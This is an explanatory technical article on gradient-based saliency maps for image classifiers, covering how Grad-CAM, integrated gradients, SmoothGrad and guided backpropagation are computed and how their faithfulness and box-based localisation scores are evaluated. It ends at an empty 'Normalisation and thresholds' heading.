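# Gradient-based saliency maps as explanations: how Grad-CAM, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad and guided backpropagation perform on object localisation and on tests of faithfulness

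## What saliency maps are and what they are asked to show

A saliency map is an array of numbers, one for each pixel or region of an image, intended to show how much each mattered to a model's output. Software usually draws the array as a heatmap over the image. The models here are image classifiers, neural networks that take a photograph and return a label such as "greyhound" or "soup bowl". The maps come from gradients, which are quick to compute for any such network.

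Four gradient methods are in wide use. Guided backpropagation changes one rule in the gradient calculation and produces sharp, edge-like maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a reference image, often plain black, to the real one. Grad-CAM computes gradients only partway back through the network and produces a coarse, blob-like map.

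Engineers use the maps for quick inspection and debugging because each takes only a few passes through the network, as *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026) notes. In *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026) list medical imaging, autonomous perception and industrial inspection among the fields that now depend on such networks. They add that when the stakes are high, a user wants to know whether the model used meaningful evidence or a shortcut in the background. Other researchers care little about explanation and use the same maps as an easy way to find objects.

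### Inside an image classifier

A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers. In the usual format, described in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), each pixel of a colour image has three numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue. An image 224 pixels square, a common input size, therefore contains 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network processes this list in layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters, for example 3 by 3 pixels, across its input. At every position, it multiplies the numbers under a filter by the filter's weights and adds up the products. The result is a new grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the input resembled the pattern that the filter responds to. A layer produces one feature map per filter, often hundreds, and the next layer takes them all as its input. Early filters therefore respond to simple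 patterns such as edges, and later filters respond to combinations of them, such as wheels or beaks. The feature maps also shrink from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a popular network with 50 layers, the last ones are only 7 by 7, and each position in them corresponds to a large patch of the photograph.

The ReLU (rectified linear unit), applied between layers, passes positive values and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(x) = max(0, x). Without something like it, a stack of convolutional layers would reduce to one weighted sum.

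The last layer gives each class a number, the class score, and a final step turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

The gradient of a class score is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input. Each slope is the rate at which the score changes when that number changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If the slope for a pixel's red value is 0.02, raising that value by 1 raises the score by about 0.02. Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, computes these slopes by applying the chain rule layer by layer from the output back to the input. One backward pass computes all 150,528 slopes for a 224 × 224 RGB image.

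At each ReLU, a slope passes back only where the value going forward was above zero. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* has a small example. A ReLU receives the values 1, 0, −1 and −10, and the slopes arriving from the layer above are 0.4, 1.1, −0.5 and −0.1. Only the 0.4 gets through, and the other three become zero. (This is the rule that guided backpropagation changes.)

### The vanilla gradient

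The plainest saliency map is the gradient itself. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, took the class score S, differentiated it with respect to the image I at the particular photograph I₀, and called the result w:

w = ∂S/∂I, evaluated at I₀

Each pixel has three slopes, one per colour, and the map uses the largest in absolute value. This map is now usually called the vanilla gradient. The slopes are those of the class score rather than the probability, since a probability can rise just because the scores of other classes fall.

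Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model, S(I) = wI + b, where a pixel with a large weight is important to the score. A deep network is not linear, but it can be approximated by a linear model close to a given image I₀, with the gradient as the weights. The pixels with the largest gradients are those that need the least change to affect the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues expected these pixels to "correspond to the object location in the image". Much of the later trouble with saliency maps begins with this inference from what changes the score to where the object is. The inference had some support, though. They turned their maps into boxes for the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest and, with a network that had never been trained on boxes, had an error of 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner.

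Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used the same linear model to criticise the method. If f(x) = wx + b, the gradient is w, which does not depend on the image x.

Suppose a model scores a two-pixel image as 3x₁ + x₂. If the first pixel is 0 and the second is 200, the score is 200, and all of it comes from the second pixel. Yet the gradient is (3, 1), which gives the first pixel three times the weight of the second. If the two values are swapped, the score becomes 600, all of it from the first pixel, and the gradient is still (3, 1). The gradient measures sensitivity, which is how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly, and it doesn't necessarily show which pixels produced the score.

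Fong and Vedaldi get a different answer by gradually deleting pixels instead of changing them slightly. For the linear model, this gives each weight times its pixel value, which is (0, 200) for the first image and (600, 0) for the second. That looks much more like an explanation, but it depends on the choice to treat a black pixel as an absent one.

In a deep network the gradient does vary with the image, because different images activate different ReLUs. Fong and Vedaldi think this reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, and they suggest it may be why vanilla gradient maps tend to be diffuse, with strong responses where a person sees nothing relevant.

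### ImageNet and its boxes

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million web photographs in 21,841 categories. The name usually means the subset that Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues prepared for an annual contest and described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). This subset has 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each image has one label, even if it shows other objects.

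All the validation and test images, and about 40% of the training images, also have hand-drawn boxes, which are upright rectangles that fit tightly around the visible parts of each instance of the labelled object. One online worker drew each box, another checked that it was tight, and a third checked that every instance had a box. The 50,000 validation images have 64,058 boxes. When the organisers audited ten categories, 99.2% of the boxes were accurate and 97.9% of the images had all the boxes they needed, so the arguments over box scores are not about inaccurate boxes. Object size is a bigger problem. In the average class the object fills 35.8% of the image, so it is hard to miss completely.

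The organisers added the box task in 2011 to test whether algorithms learned the object itself "rather than its image context". They evidently realised that a program could label an image correctly from the object's surroundings.

An ordinary classifier trains only on image labels. Using it to locate objects is called weakly supervised localisation, which is attractive because labels are far cheaper to collect than bounding boxes.

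### Where the object is, and what the model used

People use saliency maps to find out where an object is in an image and what the model used to classify it. One map can show both if the classifier recognises objects by their own features.

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a photograph of a locomotive. Locomotives nearly always stand on rails, so a network can do well at recognising them by detecting rails. If the network works this way, a map that correctly shows what it used will highlight the rails, and so can't also correctly show where the locomotive is.

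*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) describes a classifier that recognised trains by rails, boats by water and horses by a copyright watermark. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) examined the horse case in detail in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. About a fifth of the horse pictures in a standard dataset had a photographer's source tag in the corner, and a heatmap for one classifier (an older design, not a neural network) highlighted the tag. The heatmap alone would only have been grounds for suspicion, but cutting out the tag sharply weakened the "horse" decision, and pasting it onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the answer from car to horse. Removing the tag hardly affected a neural network trained on the same photographs, but that network recognised aeroplanes partly by the plain blue padding at the edge of the image.

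Kolesnikov and Lampert (2016), in *Improving Weakly-Supervised Object Localization By Micro-Annotation*, give a rough count of the ImageNet classes for which a network's maps mark a companion of the object, such as snow for snowmobiles. For each class, they gathered the image regions that the maps had marked as the object, grouped them into a few clusters by appearance, and had a person say whether each cluster showed the object or a companion. In 182 of the 1,000 classes, at least one cluster showed a companion. Labels alone cannot prevent this, because if every train picture has tracks in it, a network cannot learn from the labels which of the two is the train.

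Deleting the companion clusters from the maps then raised localisation for speedboats from 42% to 80%. The network had not changed, so if it had been relying on water, it still was, but the higher-scoring maps no longer showed this.

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, give a general condition for locating an object with a saliency map. In a perfect map, where each patch's value is the true probability of the label given that patch, keeping everything above some cut-off recovers the object only if every part of the object is at least as strongly tied to the label as every part of the background. Ducks don't meet this condition, because water is a better sign of "duck" than a duck's feet, which are seldom visible. Any cut-off low enough to include the feet also includes the water.

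Classifiers sometimes label an image with an object that isn't in it. There is then no object to locate, but we can still ask what the model used to choose the label. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected photographs of bird feeders that ImageNet classifiers label as hummingbirds, and of graffiti that they label as freight cars, with no bird or freight car in the picture.

### Faithful and plausible

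A map is faithful if it marks what the model used. Writing about language models in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish this from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to humans. For the watermark classifier, a neat outline of the horse would be plausible but unfaithful, while a map marking the watermark would be faithful even though it looks absurd. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, and give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

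They also argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by eye, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and not need the explanation. The same defect affects human-made answer keys, which record what a person thinks the model ought to use. They suggest asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful, because every explanation simple enough to read leaves something out.

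ImageNet's boxes are an answer key of this kind. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, point out that a box score compares the map with the image and its label, without reference to the model. A program that ignored the classifier and outlined the main object would score very well. Conversely, if a classifier uses context, even a faithful map of it will score badly, as *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) observes.

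The bounding boxes still provide some evidence about explanations. Kolesnikov and Lampert found no companion cluster in most classes, and if a network mainly uses the object, a map that highlights a region far from it is probably wrong. But this inference assumes that the network uses the object, when the map was supposed to show what the network uses.

Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, measured localisation and faithfulness on the same networks. They trained one network to distinguish three types of brain tumour, then trained another with an added objective that rewarded it for giving consistent Grad-CAM maps when the scan was flipped or cropped. With the added objective, the share of scans where the map's peak fell inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%. Of three faithfulness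 measures, all of which alter the image and track the model's output, one improved, one got worse and one stayed the same. The differences were small and the experiment used a single random seed, so it doesn't show that faithfulness improved, but it doesn't rule out an improvement either.

Both networks classified over 94% of pituitary tumours correctly, but the peak of the map fell inside the tumour less than 13% of the time. Earlier work had found that tumour type in this dataset can be predicted from things other than the tumour. The maps may therefore have been faithful to networks that relied on those other things, or they may have been inaccurate, and measuring overlap with the tumour cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

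*Saliency Maps* shows a photograph of a dog beside a book. A standard network labelled the photograph "greyhound" with 35% probability. The vanilla gradient and SmoothGrad marked the dog and some patches around the book, while Grad-CAM marked only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have used something in the book, and looking at the picture does not settle which.

A more informative test has to involve the model. Some researchers scramble the network's learned weights, or retrain it on random labels, and check whether the map changes. Others hide the pixels that the map ranks highest and check whether the class score falls further than when they hide other pixels. Researchers can apply a stricter test by planting a cue, such as a watermark deliberately added to the horse images, so that they know in advance what the model relies on. In stability checks, they alter an image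 without altering the prediction and measure how much the map changes. Other experimenters show people the maps and measure whether they judge the model more accurately. Jacovi and Goldberg warn that this last kind of test measures usefulness, and that an unfaithful explanation can pass it.

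## How to compute the four maps

All four methods modify the vanilla gradient, for different reasons. A network small enough to work out by hand separates three of them. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Here x can stand for the brightness of a single pixel and f for the class score. The ReLU is active below x = 1, where f(x) = x, and outputs zero from x = 1 upwards, where f(x) stays at 1. The gradient is therefore 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 at x = 2.

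The gradient is zero at x = 2 because the score has flattened there, so a small change to the pixel has no effect. This flattening is called saturation. But the whole score still depends on this pixel, since darkening it to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0.

### Guided backpropagation

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation mainly to show what a network had learned, rather than to explain single classifications. The paper's network had no max-pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small window. The usual inspection tool was Zeiler and Fergus's deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a network backwards from one activation to the image. To get back through a max-pooling layer, it needs a record of where each largest value came from. Without these records, the deconvnet produced no sharp, recognisable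 structure for the new network's later layers.

Their remedy changes only what happens at each ReLU on the way back. Let z be the value that entered the ReLU on the forward pass, and g the slope that arrives from the layer above. The value passed down is:

- in ordinary backpropagation, g if z > 0, otherwise 0
- in the deconvnet, g if g > 0, otherwise 0
- in guided backpropagation, g if z > 0 and g > 0, otherwise 0

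If z is 1 and g is −0.4, ordinary backpropagation passes down −0.4 and guided backpropagation passes down 0. A negative g means the neuron lowers the output being explained, and Springenberg and colleagues wanted to see only what raises it.

*Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains that a pixel stands out only if some path from it to the output has every ReLU active and every slope positive. Many pixels have no such path and are exactly zero in the map, which helps to explain why the maps look so clean.

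Guided backpropagation takes one forward and one backward pass, the same as the vanilla gradient. The user has little to set besides the class, but has to override the backward rule of every ReLU in the network. A network with a different activation function needs an adapted rule.

Springenberg and colleagues call the result an "imputed" version of the gradient, and a value in the map doesn't give the rate at which the score changes. The toy network shows how much the two can differ. At x = 0.5 the ReLU receives 0.5, so it is active. The gradient arriving from above is −1, because f subtracts the ReLU's output. Ordinary backpropagation passes the −1 down, where it meets the minus sign in 1 − x, and the two cancel to give the correct gradient of 1. Guided backpropagation sets the −1 to zero, so it gives 0. At x = 2 the ReLU is inactive and the result is also 0. The map is therefore blank for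 every x, even though x is the network's only input. More generally, guided backpropagation can miss evidence that raises the score by switching off a neuron that was lowering it.

In 2014, the case for guided backpropagation was based on how its maps looked. Springenberg and colleagues added max-pooling to their trained network to supply the records of maximum positions that the deconvnet needs, and guided backpropagation still produced cleaner images. Sharpness turned out to be weak evidence, because the method later failed a test of whether its maps depend on the trained model at all.

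### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, introduced by Sundararajan and colleagues, addresses saturation by taking the slope of the output at many points on a straight line from a reference image to the real one, rather than only at the real image. If the output rises anywhere along that line, some of the slopes will be above zero.

Write x for the image, x′ for the reference image and F for the model's output. The value for input number i is

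IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + α(x − x′)] dα

The integral is the average slope along the line, and the factor in front is the distance that input i travels. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m steps:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ [∂F/∂xᵢ at x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)], for k = 1 to m

In practice, the user makes m blends of the reference and the photograph, each in a different proportion, and computes an ordinary gradient for each blend. The user then averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the photograph minus the reference. With a black reference, the blends are copies of the photograph at increasing brightness.

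In the toy network, take x = 2 and a reference of 0. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half, so the average slope is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives the pixel a credit of 1, which is the whole score.

This agrees with f(2) − f(0), and not by luck. The values always add up to the difference between the output for the image and the output for the reference:

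Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. As α grows by a small amount dα, F changes by the sum over all inputs of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F/∂xᵢ × dα. Adding up these small changes from α = 0 to α = 1 shows that the total change in F equals the sum of the integrated gradients.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that completeness gives a meaning to the size and sign of each value. Suppose a network gives "greyhound" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph and almost 0 for the black baseline image. The values over all the pixels then add up to about 0.9, the difference between the two probabilities, and a patch whose values total 0.3 accounts for about a third of it. The slopes in a vanilla gradient map generally don't add up to that difference.

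It also provides a check on the arithmetic. With 4 steps, the sum for the toy network is 0.5 instead of 1 (counting the slope at the corner, x = 1, as zero). With 20 steps it is 0.9, and with 200 steps 0.99. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of the right answer. They recommend computing F(x) − F(x′) separately and adding steps if the attributions don't sum to it. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so a map takes 20 to 300 times as much computation as a vanilla gradient, although a graphics processor can handle many steps at once.

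Completeness fixes the total attribution, but there can be several reasonable ways to divide it among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a reference of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line between these points, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients gives it all the credit. Another method, Shapley–Shubik, switches the inputs from their reference values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the results, which gives each input 1/2. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one is somewhat subjective.

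Integrated gradients would still be complete if it followed a curved path from the reference to the image, but "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" proves that only the straight path always gives equal credit to two inputs that play identical roles in the function and have equal values. The paper argues from such axioms on the grounds that no experiment could separate a bad map from a badly behaved model, or from the effects of feeding the model unnatural images. Several later tests in this field are attempts to get round that problem.

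The user has to choose the reference image, and this choice matters more than the number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues ask for an image with a score near zero and no signal of its own. The second condition is needed because someone could make tiny, carefully designed changes to a photograph of a microscope until its "elephant" score was zero, and a map computed from that reference would partly describe the microscope. Sundararajan and colleagues chose a black image over random noise, which would also qualify, because they expected black to give cleaner edges. *Saliency Maps* mentions plain grey, or a set of reference images, as alternatives.

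With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero wherever the photograph is black, so the map is zero there too, however much the model relies on those pixels. If a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball will be blank in the map.

F can be either the class score or the probability, and the two can give different maps. Sundararajan and colleagues define F as a function that outputs a number between 0 and 1, and use the probability for their ImageNet maps.

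### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad is meant to reduce the speckle in plain gradient maps. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) suspected that most of the speckle comes from meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the gradient. Training teaches a network to predict the right label, but nothing in it keeps the gradient steady between nearly identical images.

They checked this on one pixel of one photograph. They moved in small steps from the photograph to a copy with so little noise added that a person can't tell the two apart. The network classified every image on the way correctly, but the slopes for the pixel's red, green and blue values changed a great deal. If the slope at the exact photograph is partly an accident, an average over its neighbourhood should be more informative:

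M̂(x) = (1/n) × Σ M(x + εᵢ), for i = 1 to n

Here M is the map from any gradient method, and each εᵢ is a fresh array of random noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The user makes n noisy copies of the image, computes a map for each and averages the maps. Mucsányi and colleagues say the noisy copies should stay within the valid range of pixel values. Simonyan and colleagues had already averaged their vanilla gradient maps over ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph.

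SmoothGrad has two settings, the noise level σ and the number of noisy copies to average. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with σ at 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, or about 26 to 51 on the usual scale of 0 to 255. Less noise leaves speckle in the map, while more noise starts to obscure the structure of the image. They saw little change beyond 50 copies, so a typical map takes 50 forward and 50 backward passes. They chose these values by eye, mainly for one network, and found that the best noise level varied from image to image.

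SmoothGrad can be combined with any other gradient method, and Smilkov and colleagues thought it improved both integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. With integrated gradients, 50 noisy copies at 50 integration steps each require 2,500 forward and backward passes for one map.

It does little for saturation. In the toy network at x = 2, a noisy copy has a slope of 1 only if the noise takes it below 1. With σ = 0.5 that means a draw more than two standard deviations below the mean, which has a probability of about 0.02, so the smoothed gradient is about 0.02. With 50 copies there is roughly a one in three chance that none of them gets below 1 and the map still reads exactly zero. The results for the toy network are:

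| Method | x = 0.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, reference 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.02 |

The integrated gradients row is in different units from the others. It gives a share of the score, while the vanilla and SmoothGrad rows give slopes.

The original SmoothGrad paper leaves open whether the method removes noise or information. Smilkov and colleagues say it is not known in advance whether the scattered pixels reflect something true about how the network classifies. If they do, smoothing makes the map less faithful. They also acknowledge that the improvement might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently. They found that maps for about 200 images looked more coherent, which is evidence of plausibility.

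### CAM and Grad-CAM

The pixel-level methods can also produce similar maps for different classes, such as "cat" and "dog" in a photograph of both animals. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows two guided backpropagation maps that are nearly identical in this way. The Grad-CAM method produces maps that differ by class but lack fine detail.

It grew out of an earlier method, class activation mapping or CAM, which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, devised for networks with a particular ending. In such a network, the last convolutional layer produces feature maps A¹, A² and so on. The next step, global average pooling, reduces each feature map to its average. The class score is then a weighted sum of these averages, with one weight wₖ per feature map for the class in question:

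S = Σₖ wₖ × (average of Aᵏ)

Averaging and weighted summing can be done in either order, so the score is also the average of a single grid, Σₖ wₖAᵏ. This grid is the CAM. Each cell shows how much that position adds to the score, ignoring any constant term in the last layer. Enlarging the grid to the size of the photograph produces a heatmap. Computing the CAM requires only one forward pass and no gradients.

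CAM's drawback is that it requires the network to have a special ending. To use it on three popular networks, Zhou and colleagues had to remove the final layers, add a new convolutional layer and global average pooling, and train the networks further on ImageNet's training images. Classification got worse by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases. The resulting map also explains the rebuilt network rather than the original.

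Selvaraju and colleagues found a substitute for the weights that works for any convolutional network. They compute the slope of the class score with respect to every cell of every feature map in a chosen layer, and average the slopes over each feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) × Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

where Z is the number of cells in the feature map. The Grad-CAM map is the weighted sum of the feature maps, with negative values set to zero:

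L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

The software then enlarges this grid to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps between cells with smoothly changing values.

For a network that already ends in global average pooling, Grad-CAM's weights equal CAM's up to a constant factor. Each cell contributes wₖ × Aᵏᵢⱼ / Z to the score, so the slope is wₖ/Z for every cell in the feature map, and so is the average. The factor 1/Z is the same for all the feature maps and disappears when the software rescales the map for display. Grad-CAM at the last convolutional layer of such a network is therefore CAM with the negative values removed. ResNet-50 is one such network, with Z = 49.

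In this example, a layer has two feature maps of 2 by 2 cells. The weight of each map is the average of its slopes, which is 0.5 for map 1 and −0.25 for map 2.

| Cell | Map 1 | Slope for map 1 | Map 2 | Slope for map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 − 0.25 × map 2 | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 4 | 0 | 0 | −0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 2 | 1 | 2 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
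| Bottom right | 0 | 0 | 4 | −0.25 | −1 | 0 |

The heatmap is hottest at the top left, fainter at the top right and blank along the bottom. Averaging the slopes makes the top-left cell hottest even though the slope there for map 1 was 0, and this effect causes problems in tests with planted evidence.

The final ReLU removed the −1 at the bottom right, where the evidence counted against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues argue that such regions probably belong to other objects. They tested the ReLU by drawing boxes from the maps on ImageNet's validation images. The network got the class or the box wrong for 59.7% of images with the ReLU and 75.0% without it. Using the largest slope instead of the average barely changed the error, which was 60.0%. Taking absolute values of the slopes lowered it slightly, to 58.2%, but they thought the maps looked worse. These figures measure how well the maps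 locate objects. The discarded values may be more useful for explaining why a score is low, and Selvaraju and colleagues suggest reversing the sign of the slopes to show them.

The main setting in Grad-CAM is the layer. The last convolutional layer is the usual choice because its feature maps respond to whole parts of objects but still preserve position. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the earlier the layer, the less well the maps locate objects. However, the last layer has low resolution. In VGG-16, an older network that many of these studies use, its feature maps are 14 by 14, so each cell covers a 16 by 16 block of a 224-pixel image. In ResNet-50 they are 7 by 7, so each cell covers a 32 by 32 block and the whole map has only 49 values. Grad-CAM maps have smooth outlines because the values are interpolated to the size of the image.

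Grad-CAM takes the least computation of the four methods because it needs only one forward pass and a backward pass that stops at the chosen layer. The backward pass can also start from outputs other than a class score, and Selvaraju and colleagues made maps for the words of an image caption and for answers to questions about a picture.

Guided Grad-CAM restores the detail by multiplying the stretched Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map, pixel by pixel. In an image of a cat beside a dog, the resulting map for the label "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and pointed ears and leaves out the dog. Grad-CAM determines which region appears, while guided backpropagation supplies all the fine detail, including any errors in it.

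### Display choices that change the picture

Each of these methods produces an array of numbers, which software then turns into colours. Two people can compute the same array and publish pictures that look quite different.

Pixel-level methods compute three values for each pixel, one per colour, which the software must combine into one. The vanilla gradient map keeps the largest absolute value, while Sundararajan and colleagues combine integrated gradients across the colours. For values of 0.5, −0.5 and 0, the largest absolute value is 0.5 and the sum is 0, so the same pixel can be bright in one map and dark in the other.

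The next choice is whether to keep the signs. Smilkov and colleagues found that the better choice depends on the images. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the ink is always white, so a positive slope means that more ink would raise the digit's score. In ImageNet, a ball may be dark on a bright background or bright on a dark one, and the slope changes sign accordingly, although the evidence for "ball" is the same. They got clearer maps of ImageNet photographs from absolute values, but taking absolute values also makes evidence against a class look the same as evidence for it. Sundararajan and colleagues kept the signs for a network that grades eye disease from photographs of the retina. They saw positive values around the edges of lesions and negative values inside them, a pattern that absolute values would have hidden, and concluded that the network was using the boundary.

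SmoothGrad's result also depends on whether the software averages the slopes before or after taking absolute values. Slopes of 3 and −3 from two noisy copies of an image average to 0, but their absolute values average to 3. Taking absolute values first therefore leaves the fluctuation that SmoothGrad should cancel in the map.

Some software multiplies the gradient by the image. For a linear model, this gives each pixel's exact contribution to the score. It also makes the map look sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that the sharpness may come from the photograph. A black and white edge in the image will produce an edge in the product even if the gradient has none. The multiplication is part of the definition of integrated gradients, and leaving it out would break completeness, so these maps can also show edges that come only from the image.

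A few pixels usually have far larger values than the rest, so if the colour scale runs up to the largest value, almost everything else looks black. Smilkov and colleagues cap the values at the 99th percentile, which gives about 500 pixels in a 224 by 224 map the same maximum brightness. The picture becomes readable, but it no longer shows which of those pixels had the highest value.

Blurring a map replaces each pixel's value with a weighted average of its neighbours' values. This joins scattered specks into patches that are easier to see and to draw a box around, but it also colours pixels whose own values were near zero. Blurring differs from SmoothGrad, which averages each pixel's value over many noisy copies of the image and doesn't mix neighbouring pixels in the map.

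Most software rescales each map to fill the full colour range, so red means only that a value is high for that image. A map whose largest value is 0.001 therefore looks as intense as one whose largest value is 10, and readers cannot compare colours between two images unless both maps use the same scale.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Many newer image classifiers are vision transformers, which have no convolutional feature maps. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. A common model, ViT-B/16, uses patches of 16 by 16 pixels, so a 224 by 224 pixel image becomes 196 tokens. The model adds a classification token, which gathers information for the final decision. In each layer, a step called attention updates every token with information from the others. Several attention "heads" do this in parallel, each with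 its own pattern of which tokens draw on which.

The vanilla gradient, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad require only gradients with respect to the pixels, so they work unchanged on attention-based models. Grad-CAM also requires feature maps, so someone has to choose what to use in their place. Eshghi and colleagues stress that this choice matters. Convolution keeps information near its original location, whereas attention can move it across the whole image.

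In *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026) identify six places in each transformer layer from which one can take the "feature maps", including the tokens before attention, the attention pattern, and the tokens at the end of the layer. One can average the gradients over the patch tokens or take them from the classification token alone. With several attention heads, one can merge the results before or after the ReLU. The user also has to choose a layer and an output to differentiate, drop the classification token, and reshape the remaining values into a 14 by 14 grid.

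ViT-B/16 has 12 layers, so the six places and two kinds of slope already give 144 possible maps for one image and one class. Wall and colleagues computed a large set of them for a photograph of a terrier that the model had classified correctly. Some maps marked the dog, some marked its surroundings and some looked almost like a negative of the dog. The last layer, the natural choice in a convolutional network, often did worse than the middle ones. Some of its maps were nearly blank because only the classification token is used for the final decision, so changing a patch token at the end of the last layer has no effect on the score.

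One photograph can't show which version is best, and the paper doesn't claim that it does. But it does show that "we used Grad-CAM" doesn't specify which map was computed when the model is a transformer. An author could try several versions and print the most convincing one, perhaps without meaning to mislead, and readers couldn't tell.

Wall and colleagues then checked how often authors say what they did. They searched for papers from 2021 onwards in the open archives of several large computer vision and machine learning conferences and in the journal *IEEE Access*. Of about 550 candidates, 175 had applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to a vision transformer. They sorted these by how the authors supported the method:

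| What the paper gave as support | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only work on convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Its own justification, or earlier work that it followed on transformers | 26 | 15% |
| Relevant work on transformers, without saying that it used that method | 18 | 10% |
| Only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| Nothing | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 better-documented papers, 13 described a distinct version of their own and the other 13 followed an existing one. Five of the papers with their own version did not specify exactly where in the layer they took the values from.

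The audit covers a limited set of venues. The table counts citations and explanations, so it may underrate papers whose authors published their code. For instance, the software library in the fourth row commonly takes the tokens just before attention, and a reader who knew the version and settings could probably reproduce the map. Of the 175 papers, 135 used the maps only as illustrations, 23 used them as a component of a larger system, and 17 used them for measurement. In the last two groups, 40 papers in total, an unreported choice of layer or token could change the results.

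## How to turn a map into a box and score it

ImageNet's annotators drew rectangles, while a saliency map is a grid of numbers. To compare the two, researchers turn the map into a rectangle as well. The usual procedure is:

1. Normalise the map so that its values run from 0 to 1.
2. If it is a pixel-level map, such as a vanilla gradient, blur it and rescale it.
3. Binarise it: pixels at or above a threshold count as object and the rest as background.
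4. Find the connected regions of object pixels and keep the largest.
5. Draw the tightest upright rectangle around that region.
6. Compute the intersection over union (IoU) with the hand-drawn box, which is the area of overlap divided by the area the two boxes cover together.
7. Count a pass if the IoU is at least 0.5. If the image has several hand-drawn boxes, matching one of them is enough.

Suppose the hand-drawn box around a dog is 100 by 100 pixels. The map is brightest on the head and chest, and the resulting box is 60 by 60 and lies inside the true one. The overlap is 3,600 pixels and the boxes together cover 10,000, so the IoU is 0.36, which fails. With a lower threshold, the same map counts more of the dog's body as object, so the box grows to 80 by 80 and the IoU rises to 0.64, which passes.

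A pass mark of 0.5 is fairly lenient. For this dog, a square inside the true box passes if its sides are at least 71 pixels, and a square containing the true box passes if its sides are at most 141 pixels. A box of the right size can be up to 33 pixels too far to one side and still pass.

Without the blur, binarisation turns a speckled pixel-level map into separate dots, and the largest connected region may be only a few pixels across. In *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, an extended version of their earlier paper, Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020) tried several amounts of blur on gradient maps. They found that wider blurs located objects better, up to a point, and chose a kernel size of 127, more than half the width of a 224-pixel image. A blur that wide removes nearly all the fine detail that distinguishes these maps from Grad-CAM's, so the score reflects the blur as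 well as the gradient.

### Normalisation and thresholds

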